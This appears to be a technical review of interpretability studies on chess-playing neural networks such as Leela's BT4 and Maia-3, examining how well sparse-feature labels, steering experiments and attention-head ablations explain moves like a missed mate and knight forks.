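The feature for mate threats by the opponent's queen comes closest to what a chess player would call seeing a threat. Its rule requires a square where the opponent's queen threatens to give mate in one. Precision is 67.0%, so about 330 of every 1,000 activations fall on squares where the queen has no such threat. Recall is 10.0%, so the feature does not activate on about nine in ten squares where the threat exists.

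So an analyst who finds the feature active in a new position cannot conclude that there is a mate threat, because on these figures the odds are about two to one in favour. Finding it inactive is even less informative, because it is usually inactive even when there is a threat.

How Lin and colleagues counted affects how far these figures extend to chess positions in general. They examined at most 1,000 activations of each feature, and counted a feature as active only where it exceeded 10% of its maximum. A sample of 1,000 cases is large enough to estimate precision. The margin of error would be about three percentage points if the cases were independent, and somewhat more in practice because several squares may come from the same game.

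The recall is harder to interpret. Read plainly, the published 10% means that the feature misses nine in ten threats, but Lin and colleagues do not specify which threatened squares they counted. If 670 correct activations are 10% of the threats, there must have been about 6,700 threatened squares in the positions examined. The 10% is a fair estimate if they went through random positions until they had 1,000 activations and counted every threat on the way. If they counted threats only in positions where the feature was active somewhere, they left out every position where it missed all the threats, and the true recall is below 10%. If they compared a capped number of activations with all the threats in a larger sample, the true recall is higher.

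Lin and colleagues point out that their test counts even a faint activation on an irrelevant square as a full error, so some of the 330 false alarms may be little more than noise. Splitting the activations by strength would settle this. If precision rose to nearly 100% among the strongest activations, the label would be sound and the threshold too low.

The false alarms could also share a pattern, because the feature may respond to a queen that attacks a square near the king, whether or not the mate works. The feature is in the second of BT4's 15 layers, after only two rounds of attention, so the network has had little opportunity to check every defender and escape square. Sorting the 330 cases would show how many were near misses, where a single defender or escape square prevents the mate. If most were, "queen aimed at the king's shelter" would be a better label.

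### Feature splitting and coarse rules

Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to feature splitting, in which a decomposition divides one human concept among several narrower features. For example, one feature might cover queen mates on h2 supported by a bishop, while another covers queen mates on g2 supported by a knight. Each feature would then have low recall when tested against a rule for queen mates in general. They also mention absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. In both cases, the rule is broader than what the feature represents.

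The feature for the source square is active on only 1.7% of the squares from which BT4's preferred move starts. It belongs to the last layer, and the policy head scores a move from the vectors of its source and target squares. Those vectors must therefore contain information that favours the chosen move in the other 98.3% of cases too. That information must be in other features or in the part of the vectors that the features do not reconstruct.

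The same argument doesn't work for mate threats. Nothing in BT4's design requires it to mark every threatened mate, so if a feature is inactive, another feature may represent the threat or the network may have missed it. A researcher could distinguish these by taking the threats where the feature is inactive and looking for other features that are regularly active on them. If splitting is the explanation, a small family of features should together cover most threats and be active on few other squares. The researcher would have to choose the family on one set of positions and test it on another, because with 16,384 features per module, some combination will cover almost any set of squares by chance.

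If the family represents one concept, its members should also add similar directions to the residual stream, and suppressing all of them should make BT4 more likely to ignore a mate threat. Training smaller dictionaries would provide another check. A transcoder with 2,000 features would have less room to divide the concept, so its threat feature should have higher recall.

The limit of 30 active features could lower recall even without feature splitting. If 30 other features score higher on a busy square next to a king, Top-K sets the threat feature to zero even when its score is well above zero. This may matter more in board games than in language. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a small network trained on the board game Othello in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and found that many more features were active at once than in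 language models. In the later MLPs the number came close to 128, the width of the network, although they suspected that their training method could be improved. Checking the mate-threat feature's score before the Top-K step would show how often the limit sets it to zero.

### Ratings by human players

Precision and recall can be computed only for features with a rule. To compare features with neurons more broadly, Lin and colleagues asked three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, to score both without knowing which was which. The players scored each one from 1 to 5 on how consistent its activations were and on how complex the pattern seemed.

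| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The gap of about two points between transcoder features and neurons is the study's best evidence that the decomposition makes BT4 easier to read. The attention features were at a disadvantage because the players did not see their z-patterns. These would have helped to explain the features but would also have identified them as attention features. A feature that is active on h6 because of a bishop on c1 can look arbitrary to someone who sees only h6.

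Both kinds of features scored around the middle of the scale or lower for complexity, so what the players found consistent was often fairly simple. Lin and colleagues give only the averages, not the number of features scored or how far the players agreed. Consistency is also a weaker standard than fitting a rule. A player can give a feature a high consistency score because its examples all show trouble around a king, even if a rule for mate in one would fail in a third of cases.

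### Features in other chess networks

Lin and colleagues chose the features they tested, so their table can't show what share of BT4's features have a clear meaning. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) offer something closer to a random sample, though from a different network, Maia-3. It is a successor to Maia-2 and also predicts human moves. Like BT4, it is a transformer with one vector per square. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth of its eight layers, so that a feature in the fourth could contribute to the output of both layers' MLPs. They then annotated the first 20 features of each layer, which avoids picking the best ones because the order of the features is arbitrary.

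Their published annotations cover 38 features. They marked six as not interpretable and one as only partly interpretable. The other 31, or about 82%, have some description. Several describe tactical facts, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, a square where the player's knight could give check, or an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank. Others are vague or oddly mixed, such as "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option".

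These descriptions come from the positions where each feature is most active, and Monroe and colleagues did not test them with rules. BT4's mate-threat feature might have seemed equally convincing on that evidence alone. Monroe and colleagues chose the two layers because early results suggested that those layers were the easiest to interpret, so 82% is probably too high for the network as a whole. Writing rules for a random sample of features would combine the strengths of the two studies.

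The transcoder for Maia-3 reconstructs its targets much more closely than the BT4 transcoders do, with an error of 1.6% on normalised data, but it seems to use many more features. Monroe and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.90. If this means that 90% of the 8,192 features are inactive on a typical square, then about 820 are active, compared with 30 for BT4, and a reader would have many more features to interpret for each square.

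An earlier study looked for features of plans as well as of positions. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, worked with older, convolutional Leela networks. He took a position s(0), followed a preferred line of play to one later position and an inferior line to another, and gave a sparse autoencoder the activations of s(0) together with those of one later position at a time. He divided its 2,048 features into a group c, for what the two cases share, and a group d, for what distinguishes them. An extra penalty during training enforced the division:

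‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁.

The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign marks the inferior one. The first term is small when the features in c have the same activations in both lines. The second is small when no feature in d is active in both, since ⊙ multiplies each feature's two activations. If the method works, the features in d should show what makes the preferred line better.

The results offer little support for this. Poupart trained a linear probe to tell the preferred lines from the inferior ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the features in d and 0.537 with those in c. Guessing on balanced pairs would give about 0.5. He writes that c did better, which contradicts his table. The autoencoder had about 73 active features at a time and an explained variance of 0.81, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to be the main problem.

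Poupart interpreted two features in detail, one apparently related to protecting the king and the other to rook threats, and he describes them as "cherry-picked". He also found features that did little more than mark one corner of the board. Others were active almost everywhere in one line of play and nowhere else, so they had in effect memorised part of the training data. Someone who saw only the strongest activations of such a feature, all from similar positions, could think it was meaningful, but testing a rule for the feature on new games would reveal the mistake.

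### Sparse features in random networks

Recent work on language models gives a further reason to test labels strictly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A separate language model described each feature, then tried to use that description to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

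Heap and colleagues suggest that the random networks may have preserved structure that was already in the text. In every layer of the random networks, features tended to respond to a single word or part of a word, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. A feature's description can therefore be accurate without reflecting anything the network has learned.

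Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and made the dictionary partly random. In the version that did best, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction, which still left considerable freedom but far less than in normal training. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether editing the features changed one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A dictionary with completely random, fixed directions still reached an explained variance of 0.58. The figures for BT4 come from a different network and method, so they aren't directly comparable, but an explained variance just above 0.6 doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the network's own units.

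In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, which keeps the K highest scores for each input as Lin and colleagues' transcoders do, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the common features. If the same holds for transcoders, which Korznikov and colleagues did not test, a decomposition of BT4 is most likely to miss or distort rare tactical patterns.

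There is also evidence that autoencoders are better suited to chess than to language. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied a language model that had learned to play from 16 million written games and chose legal moves 99.8% of the time. According to Heap and colleagues, autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from this kind of trained network than from one with random weights. But that model read moves as text and had to compute where the pieces stood, whereas BT4 receives the board directly. A copy of BT4 with random weights would still have the opponent's knights in its input, so a dictionary trained on it could probably find a knight feature with near-perfect precision and recall.

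Lin and colleagues report no comparison with a random network, but their rules would make one straightforward. A researcher could train the same modules on a copy of BT4 with random weights, find the feature that best fits each rule, and compare the scores. Features for single pieces would probably still appear. The random network would be much less likely to contain one that picked out queen mates with 67% precision, because whether a queen can give mate depends on the king's escape squares, the defenders and any pieces in the queen's way.

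## Tracing one move in a position where the network misses mate

A label describes where a feature is active across many positions. To explain a particular move, an analyst also needs to know which features affected the move and how they affected each other. Lin and colleagues trace these effects in most detail for a position where White has mate in one but BT4 rates capturing a knight slightly higher.

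### Steering a feature

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's contribution, a·W, to the residual stream. A factor of −1 removes the contribution, as in ablation, while a factor of −2 subtracts it twice, leaving −a·W.

Lin and colleagues use steering to measure two kinds of effect. With a factor of −1, they can be written as

effect of feature f on move m = p(m) − p(m with f removed)

effect of f on a later feature g = a(g) − a(g with f removed).

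The first is positive when the feature makes the move more likely, and the second is positive when the feature raises the later feature's activation.

Removing a feature is a large change, so Lin and colleagues tested whether the network's response is proportional to the size of the change. In each of 100 random positions, they steered ten random features by factors from −2 to 2 and correlated the factor with the probability of the network's top move. The average absolute correlation was 0.96, and it was about the same for ten features drawn from the 100 most influential in the mate position. But most single features have little effect on a move, and nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. These correlations are therefore weak evidence about what happens when several strong features change together.

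### Building the reasoning pathway

With 30 modules and up to 30 active features per square in each, one position can involve 57,600 combinations of a feature and a square, far too many to read. Lin and colleagues keep the 200 that most influence the move they want to explain. They draw an arrow from one of these, f, to another, g, only if f's effect on g is more than 10% of g's activation. The threshold is a percentage because some features have much larger activations than others. The resulting graph is the reasoning pathway for that move.

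The approach follows the work of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues on language models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They also prune a large graph of features to a readable size, then group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes". They treat the resulting graph as a set of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model.

Their arrows come from a calculation that holds the attention weights fixed, whereas Lin and colleagues compute arrows by removing features in BT4 itself, so attention can change in response and later layers can compensate. Each of Lin and colleagues' arrows therefore has some causal support from the start. However, an arrow covers every route from one feature to another, including routes through features that the pruning discarded.

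Pruning by individual effect can also discard features that duplicate each other, even when the move depends on the job they share.

The graphs in "Circuit Tracing" include nodes for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so one can estimate how much of the computation a graph covers. For one example prompt, the stricter of two such scores was 0.61 with transcoders that span several layers and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer, the type Lin and colleagues use for BT4's MLPs. Lin and colleagues report no comparable score for BT4, so the 200 features might account for nearly all of a move's probability or for a modest part of it.

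### The position

The pieces that matter most are White's queen on h3, bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2, and Black's king on h8, rook on f7, knight on g7 and pawn on h7.

White can mate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7). The king cannot take the queen because White's bishop guards h7, and the rook cannot take it because Black's own knight is in the way. But BT4 gives Qxh7 a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to fxg7, in which the f-pawn takes the knight with check, and 26.1% to Qxd7, in which the queen captures on d7.

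This failure is unusual, since BT4 solved 99.6% of the mate-in-one puzzles. The position may reveal a weakness, but it is poor evidence of how the network finds mate when it succeeds.

Every intervention also looks stronger here because three moves have similar probabilities. A small change in a move's score changes its probability p at a rate of p(1−p), which is about 0.20 at 28.8% and 0.01 at 99%. The same change in score would therefore have about a twentieth of the effect on a mating move to which BT4 gave 99%. Lin and colleagues concentrate on moves with probabilities above 25% because the effects are clearer. This is reasonable for drawing graphs, but it makes effects in different positions hard to compare.

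It's also unclear how much the preference for fxg7 would hurt BT4's chances of winning. If taking the knight also wins easily, the result is the same, and training may have done little to make BT4 distinguish between the two moves. Running the value head on the position after each capture would show whether the network rates both as winning.

### The bishop's support of h7

Lin and colleagues found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that are active on h7 and receive contributions from d3. They interpret these as carrying the information that the bishop controls h7. To test this, they set the attention entries from d3 to h7 to zero in all three features. The features' activations on h7 dropped sharply, and the probability of Qxh7 fell from 28.75% to 23.35%.

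The probability falls, as the label predicts, and the intervention is well targeted because it leaves the bishop on the board and cuts only its connection to h7. But Qxh7 would lose the queen if the bishop did not guard h7, so a network that had entirely lost this information should give the move a probability close to zero. BT4 still gives it 23.35%, so it probably retains most of the information.

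Lin and colleagues attribute this to the duplication of features across layers. The three features do add very similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language models' assistant personas, describes a related problem. When the same information is available at several places in the input, a model can recover what an ablation removed, and the ablation then understates the feature's role.

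BT4 probably has redundancy of this kind, but the experiment had already cut the connection in all three features, so something else must have preserved the move's probability. Other features may carry the bishop's influence, or it may reach h7 through an intermediate square. The influence could also be in the part of BT4's attention that the sparse modules fail to reproduce.

Lin and colleagues then steered the three features with a factor of −2, and the probability of Qxh7 fell to 0.7%. Steering lowered the move's log odds by 4.05, more than 14 times the 0.28 drop from cutting the attention entries. Twice that 0.28 drop would have left the probability at about 19%.

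However, the two interventions differ in scope as well as strength. Cutting the attention entries removed only what d3 contributed to the features, while steering acted on everything the features added. The missing comparison is steering all three features at once with a factor of −1. Without it, it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from removing information about the bishop and how much from reversing it.

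One argument for using −2 is that undiscovered features may add to the same direction as the known ones. If so, subtracting the known features twice may cancel some of the duplicates and come closer to a full removal than a factor of −1 would. Ameisen and colleagues also reverse features rather than only removing them; their −1 is −2 in Lin and colleagues' notation.

But the subtraction may also overshoot and leave h7 with a negative amount of "bishop control". Such an unnatural value could disrupt the later layers and make the move's probability drop sharply, regardless of what the features represent.

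Experiments on language models show this is a practical concern. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that suppressing three features that could substitute for one another made the model fail at unrelated tasks, which it could still do when they suppressed only one at the same strength. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), steering at five times a feature's maximum activation changed more answers but also made the output break down in 39–74% of cases, depending on the setting. A factor of −2 in BT4 is much milder, but the three bishop features push in nearly the same direction, so their effects add up.

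A suitable control would apply vectors of the same length to h7 in random directions. Another would steer the same three features in positions where a bishop covers the target square but the best move doesn't need its support. If the best move's probability also collapsed in those positions, the 0.7% would be weak evidence about the bishop's role.

### The rook's defence of h7

Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from guarding h7. Lin and colleagues identify an attention feature in layer 0 that is active on squares an opposing rook covers along its rank. In this position, the feature is active on g7, where the rook protects the knight, and inactive on h7.

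They copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7 without changing the board. If the label is right, this should make the network treat the pawn on h7 as protected by the rook. The probability of Qxh7 fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, a drop of 1.37 in log odds. Several other features on h7 also changed.

| Feature on h7 | Module and layer | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight blocks the rook's protection | Attention, 1 | −100% |
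| Queen's checking threat supported along a diagonal | Attention, 1 | −100% |
| Attack and defence around the pawns in front of the king | Attention, 1 | −100% |
| Target square for the queen | MLP, 8 | −100% |
| Target for capturing a pawn with check | MLP, 13 | −14.8% |
| Checkmate target for the player's queen | MLP, 13 | −31.5% |

This is better evidence than the collapse to 0.7%. The network had itself produced the amount added to h7 on the next square, so adding it is less likely to disrupt later layers. The intervention also had the predicted effect on intermediate features, not only on the move. The feature labelled as the knight blocking the rook's protection switched off, as it should if the rook already protects h7.

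The small change in the feature for capturing a pawn with check makes sense too, because Qxh7 would still be check if the rook guarded the square. It would no longer be mate, yet the mate-target feature kept more than two thirds of its activation. That feature may respond partly to checks, as the rule for a mate-target feature in that layer tested only for checks. The copied activation may also not have caused the later layers to represent h7 as guarded.

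The four drops of 100% may be less decisive than they look. If the copied activation brought a few new features into the top 30 on h7, they would push others out, and a feature that narrowly missed the cut would show a fall of 100% even if its score had barely changed. Recording the scores before the Top-K step would show whether the new information had suppressed a feature or other features had merely displaced it.

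The experiment shows that adding this direction on h7 makes BT4 less likely to choose Qxh7. Lin and colleagues conclude that the capture would no longer be viable if the rook protected h7, but that already follows from the rules of chess.

This doesn't show that BT4 normally uses the feature's absence as a sign that a square is undefended. In the rule test, the coverage feature was active on only 23.8% of the squares that satisfied its rule. Its inactivity on h7 is therefore weak evidence that the rook doesn't guard the square, and would be an unreliable signal for later layers. The feature for the blocking knight is a more direct candidate for what the network uses, since it is active on h7 in the original position. If the network relies on it, removing it there should lower the probability of Qxh7.

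A control could move Black's knight away from g7 so that the rook actually guards h7. Moving the knight would also make fxg7 impossible, so the comparison should use the score of Qxh7 rather than its probability. If moving the knight lowered that score much more than copying the activation did, the coverage feature would contain only part of BT4's information about the defence.

### The pawn on g2

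Neither experiment explains why BT4 ranks fxg7 above Qxh7. To find out, Lin and colleagues tested White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Removing it from the board raised the probability of Qxh7 to 91.7%. They then put the pawn back and, on g2 only, ablated a layer-0 MLP feature that detects the player's own pawns. The result was almost the same. The table gives each move's probability, with its score before the softmax in brackets.

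| Condition | Qxh7 | fxg7 | Qxd7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 28.8% (2.04) | 35.8% (2.26) | 26.1% (1.95) |
| Pawn removed | 91.7% (3.59) | 0.26% (−2.29) | 0.61% (−1.42) |
| Pawn detector ablated | 90.6% (3.53) | 1.20% (−0.79) | 0.28% (−2.24) |

Lin and colleagues explain the change through two later features. The first is in the layer-10 MLP, is active on h3, and concerns queen exchanges. It tends to activate more strongly when the player's queen is protected, and ablating the pawn detector reduced its activation by 37%. They infer that after the ablation, the network treats the queen on h3 as unprotected and is more likely to move it.

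The other is an attention feature in layer 8 for squares from which an opposing rook or queen could threaten check. It was originally active on g2, but after the ablation its activation there fell to zero and it became active on g7. They interpret this to mean that the network now represents g7 as a source of danger and evaluates fxg7 as bad for the king's safety.

They conclude that the pawn makes White's position seem secure, and that this biases the network towards cautious play instead of an immediate win, which they call "defensive fixation". Sandmann and colleagues describe a preference for safe moves in T82, a different Leela network, but that finding can't show that defensive fixation explains the network's play in this position.

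The close match between removing the pawn and ablating its detector adds little support for the account. The detector is in the first layer and had perfect precision in the rule test, so ablating it on g2 deletes the pawn from much of the information that later layers receive. This is nearly the same as editing the board. The match does show that the feature is BT4's main record of the pawn from that point on, which is worth knowing because the original input for g2 is still in the residual stream and later layers could have used it. But it doesn't show what those layers do with the pawn.

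Removing the g2 pawn also makes fxg7 less attractive for ordinary chess reasons. Lin and colleagues describe g2 as the square in front of White's king, which puts the king on g1. Black can now answer fxg7 by capturing on g7 with the rook, which gives check along the open file unless another piece stands on g3 or g5. The g2 pawn had also protected White's queen on h3. If the piece on d7 is Black's queen, as the idea of a queen exchange suggests, Black may then be able to win White's queen. A strong player would therefore reject fxg7 on the altered board, even if they had not chosen it out of complacency on the original one.

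The scores are consistent with this. The fall in the scores of fxg7 and Qxd7 would alone have raised Qxh7 from 28.8% to about 74%, so much of its gain comes from those two moves scoring lower.

The rest of the gain is harder to explain this way. The score of Qxh7 rose by 1.55, while the combined weight of all other moves changed by only about 0.2 on the same scale. The mate doesn't depend on the g2 pawn, so a network that had calculated it correctly should score Qxh7 the same either way. The pawn seems to lower the move's score, and this part of the result could be a real bias.

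"Defensive" may not be the right word for it. BT4's top move takes a knight with check, and its third choice is also a capture. We might expect a network that prioritises safety to favour a quiet defensive move instead.

### How much of the change the proposed steps explain

Lin and colleagues tested both later features on the original board. They steered the queen-exchange feature with a factor of −2, and separately copied the check-threat feature's original activation from g2 to g7. If these features carry the pawn's influence, changing them should reproduce much of the effect of ablating the pawn detector.

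| Intervention | Move | Change in probability | Change after ablating the pawn detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen-exchange feature steered at −2 | Qxh7 | +3.62 points | +61.9 points |
| Queen-exchange feature steered at −2 | Qxd7 | +2.03 points | −25.8 points |
| Check-threat activation copied to g7 | fxg7 | −3.20 points | −34.6 points |

The queen-exchange feature accounts for about 6% of the rise in Qxh7, or 5% in log odds. Even these figures are too high, because a factor of −2 removes all of the feature and then subtracts the same amount again, whereas ablating the pawn detector reduced it by 37%. If the response is roughly linear, as Lin and colleagues found for single features, a 37% reduction would raise Qxh7 by about 0.7 points, or around 1% of the total rise.

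Ablating the pawn detector almost eliminated Qxd7, but the queen-exchange feature has the opposite effect on that move. If the network tends to move an unprotected queen, both queen moves should become more likely, and steering the feature does raise the probability of both slightly. Some other effect must have lowered the probability of Qxd7 by far more than the feature raised it.

The label is uncertain as well. Across 1,000 activations, the correlation between the feature's strength and whether the queen was protected was 0.52. Protection therefore accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the feature's activation, although Lin and colleagues call the correlation strong. The feature may respond to something else about the exchange, such as the value of the pieces involved.

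The check-threat feature does a little better in percentage points, accounting for about 9% of the fall in fxg7's probability. In log odds it accounts for only 4%, because the full change takes the move's probability almost to zero. Lin and colleagues give no corresponding figure for Qxh7. Even if every point lost by fxg7 had gone to the mate, the two features together would account for less than 7 of the 62 points.

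Adding the effects assumes they are independent. Two features could each have a small effect alone and a large one together, particularly when several moves compete for the same probability. Ameisen and colleagues often found several mechanisms contributing to one output in parallel, so a weak individual effect doesn't rule a feature out. Still, the published interventions leave about nine tenths of the change unexplained. They make it plausible that the two features play some part in BT4's choice, but fall well short of establishing the causal chain that Lin and colleagues claim.

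### Interventions that would settle the explanation

The most direct test would ablate the pawn detector while holding both later features at their original values. If the detector's influence passes through those features, the probability of Qxh7 should fall from 90.6% to near its original 28.8%. If it stays near 90%, most of the influence doesn't pass through them. A complementary test would leave the detector intact and set both features at once to the values they take when it is ablated, which would reveal any joint effect that the separate interventions missed.

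BT4's policy head helps narrow down the other routes because it computes the three moves' scores from the final vectors of five squares: h3 and h7 for the mate, f6 and g7 for the pawn capture, and h3 and d7 for the other queen move. The pawn can affect those scores only through these vectors. Researchers could run the position with and without the pawn, then swap the final vectors between the two runs one square at a time. Repeating this in earlier layers would show when the information arrives and which attention features bring it.

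Changing the board could help distinguish between the chess explanations. Replacing the pawn on g2 with a white knight would keep the g-file closed but leave the queen on h3 without the pawn's protection. If the network still preferred fxg7, the open file would probably matter more than the queen's safety. The converse test would be to remove the pawn and move White's king off the g-file, so that Black's recapture on g7 would no longer be check.

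The same features would have to matter in other positions to support "defensive fixation" as a general tendency. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which steering had different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. The 80 or so mate-in-one puzzles that BT4 failed are a suitable sample. Researchers could use half of these positions to choose a set of features linked to defence, then suppress those features in the other half. If the explanation is right, BT4 should then find many of the missed mates, and suppressing randomly chosen features of similar strength should recover far fewer.

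## Threats and defence in other positions

Any general tendency in how BT4 handles danger should appear in more than one position. Lin and colleagues describe the reasoning pathways for several other positions, three of which involve threats or defence. For all three, they inferred the tactical explanation from the features in the pathway, without the targeted interventions they had used to test their explanation of Qxh7.

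Every feature in a pathway affects the move's probability, but its label may still be wrong, and it may make the move less likely. In random positions, Lin and colleagues found about as many features that lowered the probability of BT4's top move as features that raised it. A feature for an enemy threat could therefore have a large influence because it lowers the probability of the chosen move. Their written account of the three positions doesn't give the direction or size of any feature's effect.

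### A knight move that guards h7

In one position, the opponent's queen and rook together threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to guard h7. According to Lin and colleagues, features in early layers represent the threat. An attention feature in layer 13 then marks h7 with the information that "the knight can defend h7", and another in layer 14 carries this information from h7 to the knight's target square. The researchers call this a "lookahead-to-action" mechanism.

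The proposed route makes sense because the policy head scores the move using only the knight's source and target squares. But layer 14 is the last layer, so only one MLP separates the second feature from the policy head. Removing a feature that adds to the target square's vector this late could lower the move's probability regardless of what the feature represented.

The layer-13 feature may also have a simpler meaning. Lin and colleagues describe it as a knight-movement feature. There would be no mate threat if the knight already guarded h7, so h7 must be two knight moves away. A feature that marked squares at that distance would be active on h7 with or without a threat.

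To test the defensive reading, a researcher could cut the layer-14 feature's attention entry from h7 to the target square, as Lin and colleagues did for the bishop's link to h7 in the Qxh7 position. The researcher could then repeat the cut with a pawn blocking the enemy queen's path to h7, which removes the threat without changing the knight's moves. If the feature carries information about defence, the cut should lower the knight move's score much less with the pawn in place.

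### A check that also stops a mate

In another position BT4 chooses Qc4+, which checks the enemy king along a diagonal and prevents the enemy queen from giving mate in one. The pathway includes an MLP feature in layer 1 for mate threats by the enemy queen and an attention feature in layer 4 for diagonal threats against the enemy king. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 takes the danger into account while it attacks.

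This position can't easily show that the network takes the opponent's threat into account. The opponent has to answer a check before carrying out any threat, so a network that ignored the threat could still have good reason to play Qc4+. Lin and colleagues also describe the move inconsistently, calling it an attacking continuation in one place and a checkmating move in another. If it is mate, the threat is irrelevant because the game is over.

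The layer-1 feature is in the same MLP as the feature that had 67% precision in the rule test and has nearly the same label, but they are different features. This fits the idea that the decomposition splits mate threats among several features. Lin and colleagues report no precision or recall for this layer-1 feature, the layer-4 feature, or the two attention features in the knight position.

A better test would use a position with two good checks, only one of which also stops the mate. Suppressing the threat feature should make BT4 less likely to choose the check that stops the mate and more likely to choose the other. If the two checks kept the same relative probabilities, the feature would probably have little to do with defence.

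### The sacrifice on e5

The hardest of the three positions is a middlegame in which White can sacrifice a knight with Ne5. BT4 gives this move a probability of 42.7%, higher than any other. Lin and colleagues describe it as the only move that preserves White's advantage, and write that even a strong player, such as their annotator rated above 2100, may miss it and prefer to develop the bishop with Bg2. They report no results from the annotator or anyone else trying to solve the position.

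Lin and colleagues find several reasons for the sacrifice in the pathway. Ne5 helps open the d-file for White's rook on d1 and creates mating pressure by making a later Qf7+ possible. It also helps White develop the bishop to g2 and moves the knight off the diagonal where Black's bishop on b7 attacks it. The pathway also seems to account for Qe7 as a possible reply. However, they say that it does not explicitly encode the coordination of the knights on c3.

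Reporting this omission is useful because it shows that their method can fail to find a reason they expected. But BT4 may still represent the knights' coordination, either in features the pruning discarded or in the part of the computation the decomposition misses.

The reasons they did find are hard to assess. All are sensible comments on the position, but a good player who knows Ne5 is the right move could probably assemble a similar list from almost any set of features active around the relevant pieces. Lin and colleagues could check for this by asking players to match unlabelled pathways to Ne5 and Bg2. They could also test each reason separately by changing the board. For instance, if the d-file matters to BT4's choice, moving the rook off d1 should lower Ne5's score more than Bg2's.

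### Knight forks in Maia-3

A 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong tested a tactical label much more thoroughly, though for a simpler tactic and in a different kind of network, Maia-3. Maia-3 learned to imitate human players from online blitz games and is not a superhuman engine, so its internal computations may differ from Leela's. But like BT4, it scores a move from its source and target squares.

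In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman (2026) studied the smallest version, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. He set its rating input to imitate very strong players. From Lichess games, he collected knight moves that attack the king and queen at once and leave the knight safe from capture. These forks normally win the queen, because the opponent has to deal with the check first.

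To see when a fork emerges, Litman used the logit lens, which applies the policy head to the residual stream at an earlier layer. He recorded where the fork's score first passed 2.5, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. In about 92% of cases this happened immediately after the attention part of layer 5.

He then edited the boards to find out what the jump reflected. In one version he removed the enemy queen, so that the knight move only gave check, and in another he moved the enemy king, so that the knight move only attacked the queen. He also tested the second-best move in the original positions.

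| Move | First passes the threshold at layer 5's attention |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 92% |
| Same knight move, check only | 70% |
| Same knight move, attack on the queen only | 32% |
| Same knight move, neither threat | 6% |
| Second-best move | 18% |

Litman concluded that layer 5 probably resolves forcing moves, which demand an immediate reply, and that a fork is the clearest example. The result for second-best moves suggests that the layer is not simply where all strong moves emerge. The jump also does not just reflect Maia-3's first choice, since only 34% of the check-only moves were still its top move.

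The 6% doesn't show that Maia-3 processes knight moves differently when they make neither threat, because those moves may have low scores throughout and never reach 2.5. The second-best moves can be by any piece, so comparing forks with them can't distinguish forks from good knight moves in general.

### The head first credited with forks

Litman next ablated the attention heads in layer 5 one at a time. Across 100 forks, removing head 5 lowered the fork's score by 2.94 on average, while removing any other head changed it by no more than 0.14. If the scores of the other moves stayed the same, a drop of 2.94 would divide the fork's odds by about 19. With head 5 removed, the fork was no longer Maia-3's top move in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head.

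This is much stronger causal evidence than Lin and colleagues have for their three positions, because the effect is large, changes the chosen move, and depends on one component rather than on general damage to the layer. In a later search across every layer, with 300 forks, this head again had by far the largest effect.

But in every position the fork was also a knight move. Maia-3 adds a geometric term to its attention scores, much like Leela's smolgen, and in head 5 this term gives higher scores to squares a knight's move away. Monroe and colleagues found that the geometric patterns in the largest Maia-3 are fairly stable. For a given head and square, the average correlation between positions was 0.77, compared with 0.23 for the part of attention based on the squares' contents. A head with a knight-shaped pattern may therefore show that pattern in most positions, whether or not a fork is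 available. Litman raised this problem at the end of the post.

### From fork detector to knight-move auditor

Litman (2026), in *Fork around and find out part 3*, repeated the ablation on 250 forks of king and queen by a pawn. Removing head 5 raised the fork's score by 0.10 on average, so the head that had seemed essential for forks by another piece had almost no role in pawn forks.

He then tested other knight moves. "Hollow" attacks are those that force nothing, such as an attack on a rook that can move away. Good moves are Maia-3's first choice, and bad moves are those that fall outside its top ten and have a probability of 2% or less. A negative change in the table means the head normally supports the move.

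| Knight move | Change in score when head 5 is removed |
|---|---|
| Fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
| Good move with a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet move | −0.30 |
| Hollow attack on a pawn | −0.11 |
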